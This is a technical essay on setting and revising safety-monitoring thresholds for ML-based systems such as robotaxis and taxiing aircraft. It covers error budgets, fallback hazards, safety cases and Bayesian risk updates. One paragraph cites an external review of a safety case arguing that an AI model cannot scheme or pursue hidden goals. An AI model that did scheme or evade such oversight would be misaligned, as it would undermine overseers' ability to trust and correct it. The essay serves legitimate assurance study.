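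AI monitors can drift too. If an AI judge's bias can shift by one percentage point a month and people check it every three months, the operator should allow for three points of drift. The check can also reveal a faulty monitor. Nuclear engineers investigate an instrument that has drifted more than expected, even if the drift makes it trip earlier. Similarly, if the reported rate of illegal passes fell from 2 to 0.2 overnight, the operator should find out whether the software that counts them still works.

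The method is harder to apply to AI because a proxy's error is unknown in conditions where it has never been tested. The NRC guide allows a documented upper bound where there is too little data for statistics. An operator of an AI system can also set such a bound, but it will rest on judgement.

### What an early trip costs

A low threshold makes the system safer but interrupts it more often. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure both effects. For each input *x*, they add up a safety score *S* and a mission score *M* over the rest of the trip. The mission score measures how well the system does its job. With *p*(*x*) as the probability of each input, the three measures are

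safety gain = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)]

residual hazard = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*S*(perfect model) − *S*(with monitor)]

availability cost = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)].

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without the monitor.

Guérin and colleagues tested these measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers added faults such as smoke or sun flare to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detections changed implausibly from one image to the next. In an image-by-image evaluation, it caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on 6.5% of images.

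The result looked much worse when the researchers counted accidents and driving time over 53 simulated drives. The safety gain and the residual hazard were both 0.075, so the monitor prevented only half of the accidents. The availability cost was 0.80 because a single false alarm in up to 220 images was enough to stop the car for the rest of the drive. This figure would probably be lower without the added faults, but the experiment shows that a low false-alarm rate per image can still make a system almost unusable.

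A service requirement limits the availability cost. Suppose a city allows a robotaxi company about one unnecessary withdrawal a year, and each weekly report covers 10,000 stopped buses:

| Illegal passes in a week that trigger withdrawal | Unnecessary withdrawals of a healthy fleet (true rate 2) | Chance that a week's report fails to trigger withdrawal at a true rate of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 a year | 1% |
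| 5 | 3 a year | 10% |
| 6 | about 1 a year | 19% |
| 8 | 1 in 17 years | 45% |

The nuclear standard of 2.5% requires a threshold of 3, but the service requirement needs a threshold of at least 6, so the company can't meet both with a withdrawal based on one week's count. It could, however, respond to three illegal passes by keeping the cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Seventeen unnecessary restrictions would disrupt service far less than 17 unnecessary withdrawals. Degraded operation is therefore useful mainly because the operator can justify starting it on weaker evidence.

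### Error budgets and burn rates

Google's engineers choose a response based on how quickly a service is using up its permitted failures. In the example in Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, the service level objective (SLO) is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days, which leaves an error budget of 0.1%. The burn rate is how fast failures use up that budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. In a total outage, it lasts 43 minutes.

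The share of the budget that the service has used when an alert sounds is

burn rate × length of the measurement window / 30 days.

Google recommends these starting values:

| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket |

A page interrupts the on-call engineer at any hour, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. A rule that sends an alert whenever 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes could produce 144 alerts a day while the service still met its objective.

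Once a service has used up its error budget, its team usually stops changing it. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its four-week budget halts almost all changes and releases. Google Cloud describes a policy with two earlier steps. An automated alert goes to the reliability engineers, who then call in the developers if they need help. Halting releases prevents new faults, but it would not help a hospital whose AI misreads images from its new scanners.

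Error budgets work well for minor failures that happen often enough to measure a rate. The runway network's missed signs are too rare for this. A fleet of 50 aircraft making three flights a day meets about 9,000 No Entry signs in 30 days. An objective of one missed sign per 5,000 gives a monthly budget of 1.8 misses. One miss uses more than half of that budget, yet a healthy network with a miss rate of 0.10 would miss at least one sign in about a third of months.

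Very strict objectives also leave too little time to respond. In a total outage, a service with a 99.999% objective uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds. Google suggests sending a new release to 1% of users first, which extends the time to 43 minutes. A small first stage also limits the harm from a bad robotaxi release, but it may not reveal the fault. If 1% of the fleet encounters 100 stopped buses a week and the release causes 12 illegal passes per 10,000 encounters, there is a 62% chance of seeing no illegal passes in four weeks.

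A budget also raises an objection in principle, because it allows a team some failures. In a 2024 article for the computing association USENIX, Google's Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that some of the company's products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and data loss. For these losses, they look for hazardous states that can last for some time before one occurs. An operator of a safety-critical AI system can similarly apply burn rates to frequent early warnings, such as missed images, and use the hazard analysis to set the limit for missed signs.

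### Matching the response to the decline

The mildest response is to widen a safety margin. In the runway system, the operator could accept five detections of a sign instead of six, but this would produce more false warnings.

Lower speed gives the system more time to detect a sign. At 30 knots, it has about 19 metres, or twelve images, before the pilot must react. At 20 knots, the aircraft covers less ground while the pilot reacts and brakes, which leaves about 45 metres, or about 44 images at the same frame rate. If misses were independent, a network that missed 20% of images would almost never miss more than half of the 44, but the extra images don't help if fog hides the sign in all of them.

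If performance declines only in fog, it is better to narrow the operating conditions and stop relying on the network when visibility is poor. This requires a reliable way to recognise fog. An operator can also narrow what the system tries to do. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) describes a disaster-response drone that reports only that land is flooded when it can't tell what kind of land is under the water.

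Going back to an older model is often quick, and the operator already has a record of how that model performed. Rolling back makes sense when a new release caused the decline. It would probably not have helped with the breast-screening AI whose recall rate tripled after an update to the X-ray machines. Rolling back may also reintroduce faults that the newer model had fixed, so the operator has to check that the older model's safety case holds under current conditions.

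The most drastic response is to switch the system off. For the runway network this is fairly harmless, as long as the pilots know it is off and still watch for signs themselves. Switching off a driverless car in traffic is more dangerous because there is no driver to take over.

### Fallbacks have hazards of their own

Guérin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone making an emergency landing. The monitor rejected landing zones that appeared to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected every zone, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would come down. In some cases it made the outcome worse by rejecting a good zone.

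On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that the company then told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

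An operator that plans for an average number of requests can run into this problem quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 2,400 an hour. If a power cut raises demand from 500 to 3,000 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After one hour, a car that requests help waits 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

An event that makes human help necessary can also cut off that help. The outage affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake or fire. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the cars were blocking each other, so certain cars might have to move before others could.

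Degraded operation therefore needs its own hazard analysis, for the whole fleet as well as for one car, because stopping a thousand cars at the roadside at the same time may be unsafe even if stopping one is safe. The analysis has to cover where the cars would stop, how many might stop at once, and whether the fault that triggers the fallback could also disable it.

### Who may act

At the fuel tank, the upper level triggers an automatic shutdown, but the lower one triggers an alarm. An operator then has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in the time available. Under the British guidance, engineers should consider how long this would take someone inexperienced. Unless a formal assessment supports a better figure, they have to assume that an alarm with a human response fails at least one time in ten. They should also be cautious about relying on an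 alarm if the operator may need to consult a supervisor first.

The slower the decision, the lower the threshold has to be. If the robotaxi committee meets only every four weeks, the decision can take four weeks instead of one, and the withdrawal threshold falls from 8 to 6.5. The company can avoid this by agreeing the response in advance and letting the engineer on duty order it alone. Time scales range from two minutes for the tank's automatic trip to a month in one scheme for AI assistants, so the right arrangement depends on how fast the hazard develops.

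Automatic triggering is best for responses that have to be quick and do little harm if the alarm is false, such as a lower speed limit. A person can check whether a bad reading is a data error before withdrawing a whole fleet, but the check takes time. One compromise is for the system to restrict itself after a fixed period unless someone cancels the restriction, so that it ends up in the safer state if nobody responds.

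A waiting period can also fail. In 2021, software at Google calculated from incorrect data that an important internal service needed far less computing capacity than it was using. The software delayed cutting the capacity for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, the cut then went ahead and caused a significant outage.

The alarm should also be independent of what it checks. At Britain's Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a tank's gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. The high-level alarm took its reading from the same gauge, so it did not sound and the tank overflowed. A monitor that relies on an AI model's own confidence scores has a similar weakness.

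### Returning to service

If a restriction starts at a reported rate of 6 and ends as soon as the rate falls below 6, a fleet with a true rate near 6 will keep switching between normal and restricted service by chance. Each switch can confuse passengers and staff, and each return to normal service puts the cars back into the risky conditions when nothing has really improved. The operator can prevent this with a lower reset value, for example by keeping the restriction until the rate falls to 4.

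Google recommends adding a second, shorter measurement window so that an alert can stop five minutes after the errors do, which keeps engineers from chasing problems that are already over. A safety restriction should reset slowly, because a few good days are weak evidence that the fault has gone.

Even a low reset value can mislead if the restriction changes what the metric covers. When robotaxis stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times, the rate of illegal passes may fall because the cars no longer encounter the difficult cases. If the operator lifts the restriction because the rate fell, the old rate returns. The evidence for lifting it has to come from the excluded conditions, for example through tests on a closed track or drives with a human supervisor at the wheel.

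Such evidence can take a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10 per 10,000, the operator needs about 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass. A fully repaired fleet with a true rate of 2 per 10,000 would have a 45% chance of failing this test. A larger test can allow for a few illegal passes, but it keeps the cars off the road for longer.

A good test result is also not enough if nobody knows what went wrong. When technicians find a nuclear instrument outside its expected range, the NRC guide calls for evaluating whether it works properly before returning it to service. The 2014 draft adds that engineers should re-examine the calculation behind the setpoint. If the robotaxis' reported rate rose from 4 to 8 in three weeks instead of the expected eight weeks, that would show that the assumed rate of decline was wrong. The company would have to recalculate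 its thresholds as well as repair the cars.

The operator can then return the system in stages, first with a few cars under human supervision, then with the restriction still in place, and finally in normal service. Waymo's school-bus fix passed validation, but NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after the company had reported the fix complete. If the whole fleet returned at once, every school on its routes would be exposed to a fix that may not work.

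## Writing thresholds into the safety case

If a robotaxi company has to withdraw its cars because they reached 8 illegal passes per 10,000 stopped school buses, it has to correct its safety case as well as its software, because it argued in the safety case that the cars would stay well below that rate. Engineers can find the faulty part of the argument much faster if they linked each threshold to a claim in the safety case before the cars entered service.

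### From collisions down to missed stop arms

Part of the claim tree for the school-bus hazard might look like this, with invented limits:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit per 10,000 stopped buses met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cars are acceptably safe for children near school buses | Collisions with children | 0.001 (one per 10 million) |
| 1.1 The cars rarely pass a stopped school bus illegally | Illegal passes | 10 |
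| 1.1.1 The cameras recognise an extended stop arm | Missed stop arms | 4 |
| 1.1.2 A car that has stopped for a bus stays stopped | Early departures | 4 |
| 1.1.3 Remote assistants recognise school buses | Wrong answers | 2 |

Any of the three failures at the bottom can cause an illegal pass, so their limits add up to 10. The limits for claims 1 and 1.1 together assume that one illegal pass in 10,000 ends in a collision.

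*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches lagging indicators to claims near the top of the tree and leading indicators to claims deeper down. It counts broken traffic rules as lagging indicators. But an illegal pass of a school bus can also warn of a collision, so it is a leading indicator for claim 1, even though it lags behind the missed stop arms that cause it.

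The units often change between the system level and the component level. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe an automated landing system whose top metric is the number of short landings per 10,000 landings. At the next level down, they count failures of the aircraft's position estimate in ten-second intervals, and at the lowest level they measure how closely the neural network's bounding boxes match the true ones in test data. Someone still has to show that the limits at these levels are consistent, which the paper lists as future work.

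A lower claim can be false while the claim above it is true. Suppose the cars miss 5 stop arms per 10,000 buses, leave early once and never get a wrong answer from an assistant. Claim 1.1.1 is false, but the total is 6, so claim 1.1 is still true. However, the company's argument for claim 1.1 no longer works, because the total would reach 11 if the other two failures rose to their limits.

### Why an uncrossed threshold proves little

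A year without collisions would not prove claim 1. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a week meets 520,000 a year, so at the limit it would average about 0.05 collisions a year. Even if the cars were ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, they would have a 59% chance of finishing the year without hitting a child. A single collision would be much stronger evidence against the claim than a year without one would be for it, because cars exactly at the limit would have only about a 5% chance of hitting a child in a year.

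More driving reduces this uncertainty but doesn't help with failures that the indicator doesn't count. The number of missed stop arms can stay at zero while cars recognise every bus but drive off too early, much as Waymo's did after its August release.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) treats a crossed threshold as falsifying a claim, but an uncrossed one only as support for it. When measurements are noisy, this works only if the threshold already allows for measurement error, or if engineers treat a crossing as a challenge to the claim until they have checked the crossing.

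*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) expresses the asymmetry as a formula. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it performs well enough. In simulated driving, a monitor then checks ten frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones.

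Simply adding one violation and nine good frames to the test record would leave the belief at 0.956. Herd and Heinemann add the frames and then impose a penalty, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. For one bad frame in ten, that evidence is 1/(10 + 2), or one-twelfth. If the penalty moves one-twelfth of the belief, it falls to 0.876, and the network needs over 4,400 frames without a violation to regain its old value. (Herd and Heinemann also add some uncertainty about the test data, which would make the recovery faster.)

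The penalty deliberately breaks the ordinary rules for updating probabilities, so the result is no longer the probability that the claim is true and is better used to prompt an investigation. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, and the simulator provides the position of every cone, which is not available to any monitor on a real road.

### What UL 4600 requires

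UL 4600 makes indicators a mandatory part of the safety case, as Ratiu and colleagues explain in their survey of its clauses. The company has to record violations and use the data to improve the product, and it can't rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging ones. If the company expected one collision per 10,000 illegal passes and the results suggest one per 1,000, it has to recalibrate the limit on illegal passes.

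Before releasing a software update, the company must consider whether its indicators need updating too. For Waymo's August release, engineers would have had to check whether any indicator could detect a car that stops for a school bus and then sets off again. An indicator that counted only failures to stop would have missed the new fault.

The standard also requires the company to record which version of the product each measurement came from. Suppose a tenth of the fleet receives a release that raises its rate of illegal passes from 2 to 12. The fleet-wide rate is then 3, below the alert threshold of 4, although the updated cars have passed the limit of 10. The company would see the problem if it calculated the rate for each version separately.

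UL 4600 does not specify threshold values. According to its publisher, UL, it defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. The catalogue of ANSI, the American standards body, describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company could therefore have an indicator for every claim and still set its thresholds too leniently.

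### Whether indicators can keep a safety case valid

Engineers often assume that monitoring keeps a safety case valid. Ratiu and colleagues write out the reasoning behind this assumption as a separate safety argument, so that others can challenge it. They claim that indicators keep the case valid if engineers define them well, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond effectively.

Well-defined lagging indicators capture every loss, incident and near miss of the whole system, and well-defined leading indicators give enough warning to prevent losses. Analysing a violation includes finding its root cause. How quickly the analysis must be done depends on the fleet's exposure, since a thousand cars meet the same hazard far more often than ten. The response to a violation can change the safety case, the way the fleet operates or the system itself.

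Ratiu and colleagues then raise eleven challenges to their own argument. The strongest is that there may be no sufficient set of indicators, because the system is complex and its environment is open and keeps changing. Engineers derive indicators from the claims in the safety case, and the claims from the hazards they have thought of, so a hazard they missed has neither a claim nor an indicator. Other challenges are that the analysis may take too long, that investigators may never find the cause, and that a restriction may be too weak to prevent losses.

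As a remedy, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight indicators about the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. Five of them show how these work:

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs although no lower-level indicator was violated | The indicators gave no early warning |
| A higher-level indicator is violated although the lower-level ones are not | The lower levels need more indicators |
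| The same indicator is violated again before the team has analysed the last violation | The team is overloaded, and the fleet needs immediate precautions |
| Investigators find no conclusive cause | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Violations continue after the response | The response was ineffective |

In the school-bus tree, the rate of illegal passes might reach 11 while all three indicators at the bottom stay within their limits. The tree must then be missing a cause, such as cars that recognise the stop arm but brake too late. Engineers can learn this before anyone is hurt, whereas a meta-SPI that is triggered only by an unforeseen loss is a lagging indicator and can't prevent the first such loss.

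Monitoring for continued violations could have given an early reason to doubt Waymo's school-bus fix. But Ratiu and colleagues have not tested the meta-SPIs on a real fleet and describe the set as incomplete. Meta-SPIs can reveal some gaps in the monitoring but can't show that all of them have been found.

### Finding the evidence that no longer holds

Crossing a threshold can affect distant parts of a safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change requires many others, and engineers struggle to find them all in poorly structured documents. If a camera's images start to drift, for instance, engineers need to review every claim that relies on that camera, wherever the claim appears in the safety case.

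*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed safety cases that engineers keep updating with operating data. Habli's slides based on that work, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, show checklist pages from a Boeing 757 as printed and then with pilots' annotations. A safety case that describes only the printed procedure may not describe how the pilots fly. Habli also cites the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

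In the proposal, engineers repeatedly identify the main uncertainties in the argument, monitor data about them, analyse how the data affect confidence in the claims, and respond. They prepare some responses as rules. For example, if air traffic becomes denser than the safety case assumed, software removes the parts of the argument that depend on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. Removing parts of the argument is easy to automate, but the claims above them then lack support, and somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly.

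*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that finds the affected evidence. The paper's example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. According to the safety case, a false detection is harmless because any vehicle behind keeps far enough back to stop. Cheng and colleagues write this assumption as a formula and attach tags such as "rear agent" and "braking distance". If the factory buys heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, an engineer can search for the tag and check the formula with the new distance. The tool marks in red any evidence that has become invalid.

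If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer only has to change the stored values. If some is no longer valid, the team first tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data, and has to restructure the argument only if that is impossible. The tool can check only what engineers have expressed as a formula or a metric. Cheng and colleagues advise repeating some tests even when the tool flags no problems, because the argument may have gaps.

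Denney, Menzies and Pai extend the colours to the claims above the evidence. Under their strict rule, a claim turns red if any claim directly below it is red. Under a more permissive rule, it turns red only if none of the other claims below it is green. The strict rule suits the school-bus tree, where claim 1.1 needs all three claims beneath it. A red claim 1.1 would then mean its argument had failed, which is different from a measured rate above 10.

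*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a further step, ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case that an update or a persistent alert affects and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to regenerate first. Most of this work still consists of proposals and prototypes. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

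### What a crossed threshold should change

Engineers can plan for many violations before the system enters service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, go through a safety case claim by claim and ask what could undermine each one in operation. For every answer, they define something to monitor and a trigger. Some triggers concern performance, but others are as simple as a camera left uncalibrated for six months or a car running an unapproved software version.

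One of their triggers is a rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles that is 10% higher than in the tests. In their example, the tests went so well that this higher rate still meets the safety requirement. Crossing the trigger therefore counts against the claim that the detector performs on the road as it did in the tests, but it doesn't falsify the claim that the detector is good enough.

The same reasoning gives each level of the school-bus ladder a definite meaning:

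| Level crossed | Claim in doubt | What to change in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold (4) | The fleet performs about as well as at approval | The evidence: mark the approval tests as disputed |
| Restriction threshold (6) | Engineers can correct a decline during normal service | The conditions of use: add the restriction |
| Withdrawal threshold (8) | The company can keep the cars in service and the true rate below 10 | The approval: suspend it |
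| Performance limit (10) | The cars rarely pass a stopped school bus illegally | The claim: mark it as false |

When a threshold is crossed, the first step is an impact assessment. For the missed pedestrians, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several possible findings. The tests may have been poor, the roads may differ from those the engineers expected, or the trigger may have been wrong. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. Engineers then either write a rebuttal into the safety case or act on the finding.

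A rebuttal might be that other sensors still detect the pedestrians, or that the misses happened in unusual conditions that are unlikely to return. Both are new claims, so each needs its own indicators. If the company relies on the other sensors, it should also count how often they miss pedestrians. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest that a lack of significant incidents could support a rebuttal, but that is weak evidence when incidents are rare.

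If there is no good rebuttal, the company has to limit the system's use and state the limits at the top of the safety case. Readers could easily overlook a restriction recorded only beside the camera evidence, and the top claim would still cover every street at every hour. New evidence can later support a broader claim, but engineers should keep the old results because they show why the restriction began.

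The approval needs to state the conditions under which it ends. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model cannot pursue hidden goals of its own. The review calls for triggers for reassessment, such as a model update or a jump in capability, and for explicit boundaries beyond which the safety case no longer holds. According to the review, even a good safety case "degrades silently" without them. For the robotaxis, the approval could name the software version, the permitted streets and the performance limit.

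### When an operator may move a threshold

A company under pressure may find it easier to raise the threshold than to withdraw the cars, and sometimes raising it is legitimate. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, expect violations early in commercial service, when engineers are still learning how good their assumptions were. After finding the root cause of a violation, engineers may recalibrate the threshold, or they may have to restructure the argument.

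Loba and colleagues give the example of automated trucks that are not designed for heavy snow. One indicator is how often the trucks fail to recognise it. If the rate exceeds its threshold, the engineers might conclude that the threshold was too strict, but the higher rate could directly increase the risk, because a truck that doesn't recognise heavy snow won't stop for it. The company may then have to fit better sensors or keep the trucks off the roads in more kinds of weather.

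Whether a change to a threshold is justified depends on how the company derived the threshold. The school-bus withdrawal threshold of 8 allows for a rise of 2 over four weeks. If the figures arrive a week sooner, the rate can rise by only 1.5 over the remaining three weeks, and the threshold can move to 8.5. This argument does not depend on how often cars have passed school buses.

The limit of 10 can change only if the hazard analysis changes. The analysis assumes that one illegal pass in 10,000 ends in a collision. If good evidence showed that the true figure was one in 20,000, the limit could rise to 20, and if it was one in 5,000, the limit would have to fall to 5. The fleet's clean record can't justify the higher limit. At a rate of 8, the cars make about 400 illegal passes a year, but showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20,000 ends in a collision would take about 60,000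 passes without a collision.

The rules for changing a threshold should therefore exist before anyone wants to change it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* offers a template for arguing that a system is still safe after an update. Under the template, indicators must stay within "pre-declared acceptance bounds", an audit trail must confirm that somebody revalidated and approved the revised case, and the system must show no statistically significant decline from the previous version. A system can easily meet this last condition on a small test, which may have too little data to detect even a serious decline.

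The record of a threshold change should contain the old and new values, the data supporting the request, the revised calculation and the names of those who requested and approved it. It should also list the other claims that depend on the threshold. For example, if the limit on missed stop arms rises from 4 to 6, the three lower limits add up to 12, and the argument for claim 1.1 no longer works unless another limit falls.

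An independent reviewer should repeat the calculation and apply the proposed threshold to past data. If the new value would have prevented five alarms, the reviewer can check how many of them were real. The old threshold and the response attached to it should stay in force during the review, because otherwise the company could avoid a withdrawal by filing a request.

UL 4600 provides only part of this protection. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. The company doesn't have to show the safety case to the public. An assessor could confirm that the paperwork for a higher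 threshold is in order without judging whether the new threshold is safe. Whoever reviews a threshold change needs enough technical knowledge to challenge the hazard analysis, and the authority to reject the change.

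## Revising the risk estimate as operating data arrive

Suppose the robotaxis miss 5 extended stop arms per 10,000 buses, when the limit is 4. The company then knows that one claim in its safety case is false, but not whether the danger to children near the buses is slightly greater or ten times greater. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) raises this objection to dynamic safety cases and safety performance indicators, including the authors' own earlier work. These methods indicate which parts of the argument may have failed but leave the change in risk "implicit". Denney and Pai propose linking each indicator to a model of how the accident happens, so that new data also update the estimated probability of the accident.

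### A causal diagram of a runway accident

The model is a bow-tie diagram, with the causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the harm on the right. The barriers between them are safeguards that stop one event from leading to the next. Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a controller steers it along the runway centreline. The hazard is straying too far from the centreline, and the harm is running off the side of the runway. The diagram covers one set of conditions: a wet runway at dusk with low visibility, no crosswind and a speed of 25 knots.

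It shows two of the many possible causes. The controller may malfunction and steer the aircraft away from the centreline, or something may obscure the runway markings. Four barriers should prevent the hazard: runtime monitoring, a backup controller, redundancy, and a perception failover that disengages the neural network. If the aircraft strays anyway, a fifth barrier, emergency braking, should keep it on the runway.

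Each cause has a probability, and each barrier has a reliability, the chance that it works when needed. In the simplest version of such a model, failures are independent, and an accident happens only if a cause occurs and every barrier on its path fails. Engineers multiply the probabilities of these events along each path, then add the results for all the paths.

The diagram also supplies the indicators. The target of at most one overrun per million taxi operations becomes a limit on observed overruns of one in a million operations. If a tenth of operations take place on wet runways at dusk, Denney and Pai allow one overrun in 100,000 of those. A million operations include 100,000 of that type, so this limit uses the whole allowance and leaves none for overruns in other conditions. Their starting estimate of 1.6 overruns per 100,000 operations also exceeds the limit of one in 100,000. The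 numbers illustrate the method and would not be adequate for a real approval.

### Updating the reliability of a barrier

Before approval, the perception failover failed 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability was 24/32, or 0.75. Denney and Pai represent the uncertainty in this estimate with a beta distribution, Beta(*s*, *f*), where *s* is the number of successes and *f* the number of failures. Its mean is *s*/(*s* + *f*).

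If the true reliability is *p*, the probability of seeing *y* successes and *x* failures in service is proportional to *p*^*y* × (1 − *p*)^*x*. The beta distribution has the same form, so multiplying the two, as Bayes' theorem requires, simply adds the counts:

Beta(*s*, *f*) becomes Beta(*s* + *y*, *f* + *x*), with mean (*s* + *y*)/(*s* + *f* + *y* + *x*).

In the example, the airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so the operator lets the aircraft drift further before the failover disengages the network. Over the next ten operations, the failover fails four times by its original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition because otherwise relaxing the barrier would hide the failures that the relaxation causes. The distribution changes from Beta(24, 8) to Beta(30, 12), and the estimated reliability falls to 30/42, or 0.714.

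The 32 tests carry more weight than the ten operations, so the estimate is steady but slow to change. If there had been 3,200 tests with the same share of failures, four failures in ten operations would have lowered it only from 0.750 to 0.7495. The tests were also run before the operator relaxed the barrier, so it is hard to say how much weight they still deserve. The ten operations alone give a reliability of 0.6. Herd and Heinemann's penalty for violations would make the estimate respond faster.

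### From the barrier to the accident

Denney and Pai then put the new reliability back into the model. They also update the probability that the markings are obscured, because the failover can fail only when it is needed. Four more occasions in ten operations raise that estimate from 10/200 to 14/210. To express the result, they use the risk ratio, the current accident probability divided by the approved one:

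| Situation | Failover reliability | Probability of obscured markings | Probability of an overrun | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 0.750 | 0.050 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| After four failures in ten operations | 0.714 | 0.067 | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 |
| After emergency braking is relaxed too | 0.714 | 0.067 | about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15 |

After the four failures, the risk has risen by half but is still in the "low" category on the operator's risk chart, because such charts sort probabilities into wide bands. Denney and Pai conclude that the first change may be acceptable.

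The second change lets the aircraft stray further before it brakes, which reduces the reliability of emergency braking to about 0.96. The risk rises to the "medium" category and no longer meets the target. Denney and Pai give a risk ratio of about 10, measured against the risk after the first change. The new risk is 15 times the approved risk, but an operator who reset the baseline after every change would overlook this larger increase.

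The first increase comes mainly from the estimated chance of obscured markings, which rose by a third. The barrier's chance of failing rose by 14%, from 0.25 to 0.286. An operator who saw only the violated indicator might spend money on the failover when repainting the runway would help more.

The example also counts successes inconsistently, because it includes six for the failover even though it has the markings obscured only four times. If the failover was needed four times, it failed every time, and its reliability should fall to 24/36, or 0.667. If it was needed ten times, the markings were obscured in all ten operations, and their probability should rise to 20/210, or 0.095. With the rest of the model unchanged, the risk ratio would be roughly 1.7 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. An operator therefore has to record how often each barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

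The risk ratio has one advantage over the accident probability, which is that some modelling errors largely cancel out of it. A few hundred operations are too few to check a probability of 10⁻⁵, but if the model misjudges the backup systems by the same factor before and after a change, that error has little effect on the ratio. Denney and Pai call this a step towards avoiding doubts about such small probabilities. An error that affects only one of the two estimates doesn't cancel out.

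### Why ten operations are too few

Denney and Pai's indicator for the failover allows at most two failures in ten operations. They derive it by adding one standard deviation to the mean, which gives a reliability of 0.825, or about eight successes in ten. The indicator is stricter than the approval, because a barrier that still has its approved reliability of 0.75 fails 2.5 times in ten on average.

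The probability that such a barrier fails at least three times is

1 − (0.75¹⁰ + 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ + 45 × 0.25² × 0.75⁸) = 1 − (0.056 + 0.188 + 0.282) = 0.474.

An unchanged barrier would therefore violate the indicator in about 47% of ten-operation samples. It would fail four or more times in 22% of them, so the four failures in the example are weak evidence of a decline. Exactly four failures are only 1.7 times as likely at a reliability of 0.6 as at 0.75.

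Allowing four failures instead of two would reduce the false alarms to 8%, but then a drop in the barrier's reliability to 0.5 would go unnoticed 38% of the time. Only more data would reduce both errors. To distinguish a reliability of 0.714 from 0.75 with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, an operator needs to observe about 1,300 uses of the failover. If a tenth of operations take place in these conditions and the markings are obscured in one in twenty of those, collecting that many would take about 260,000 taxi operations.

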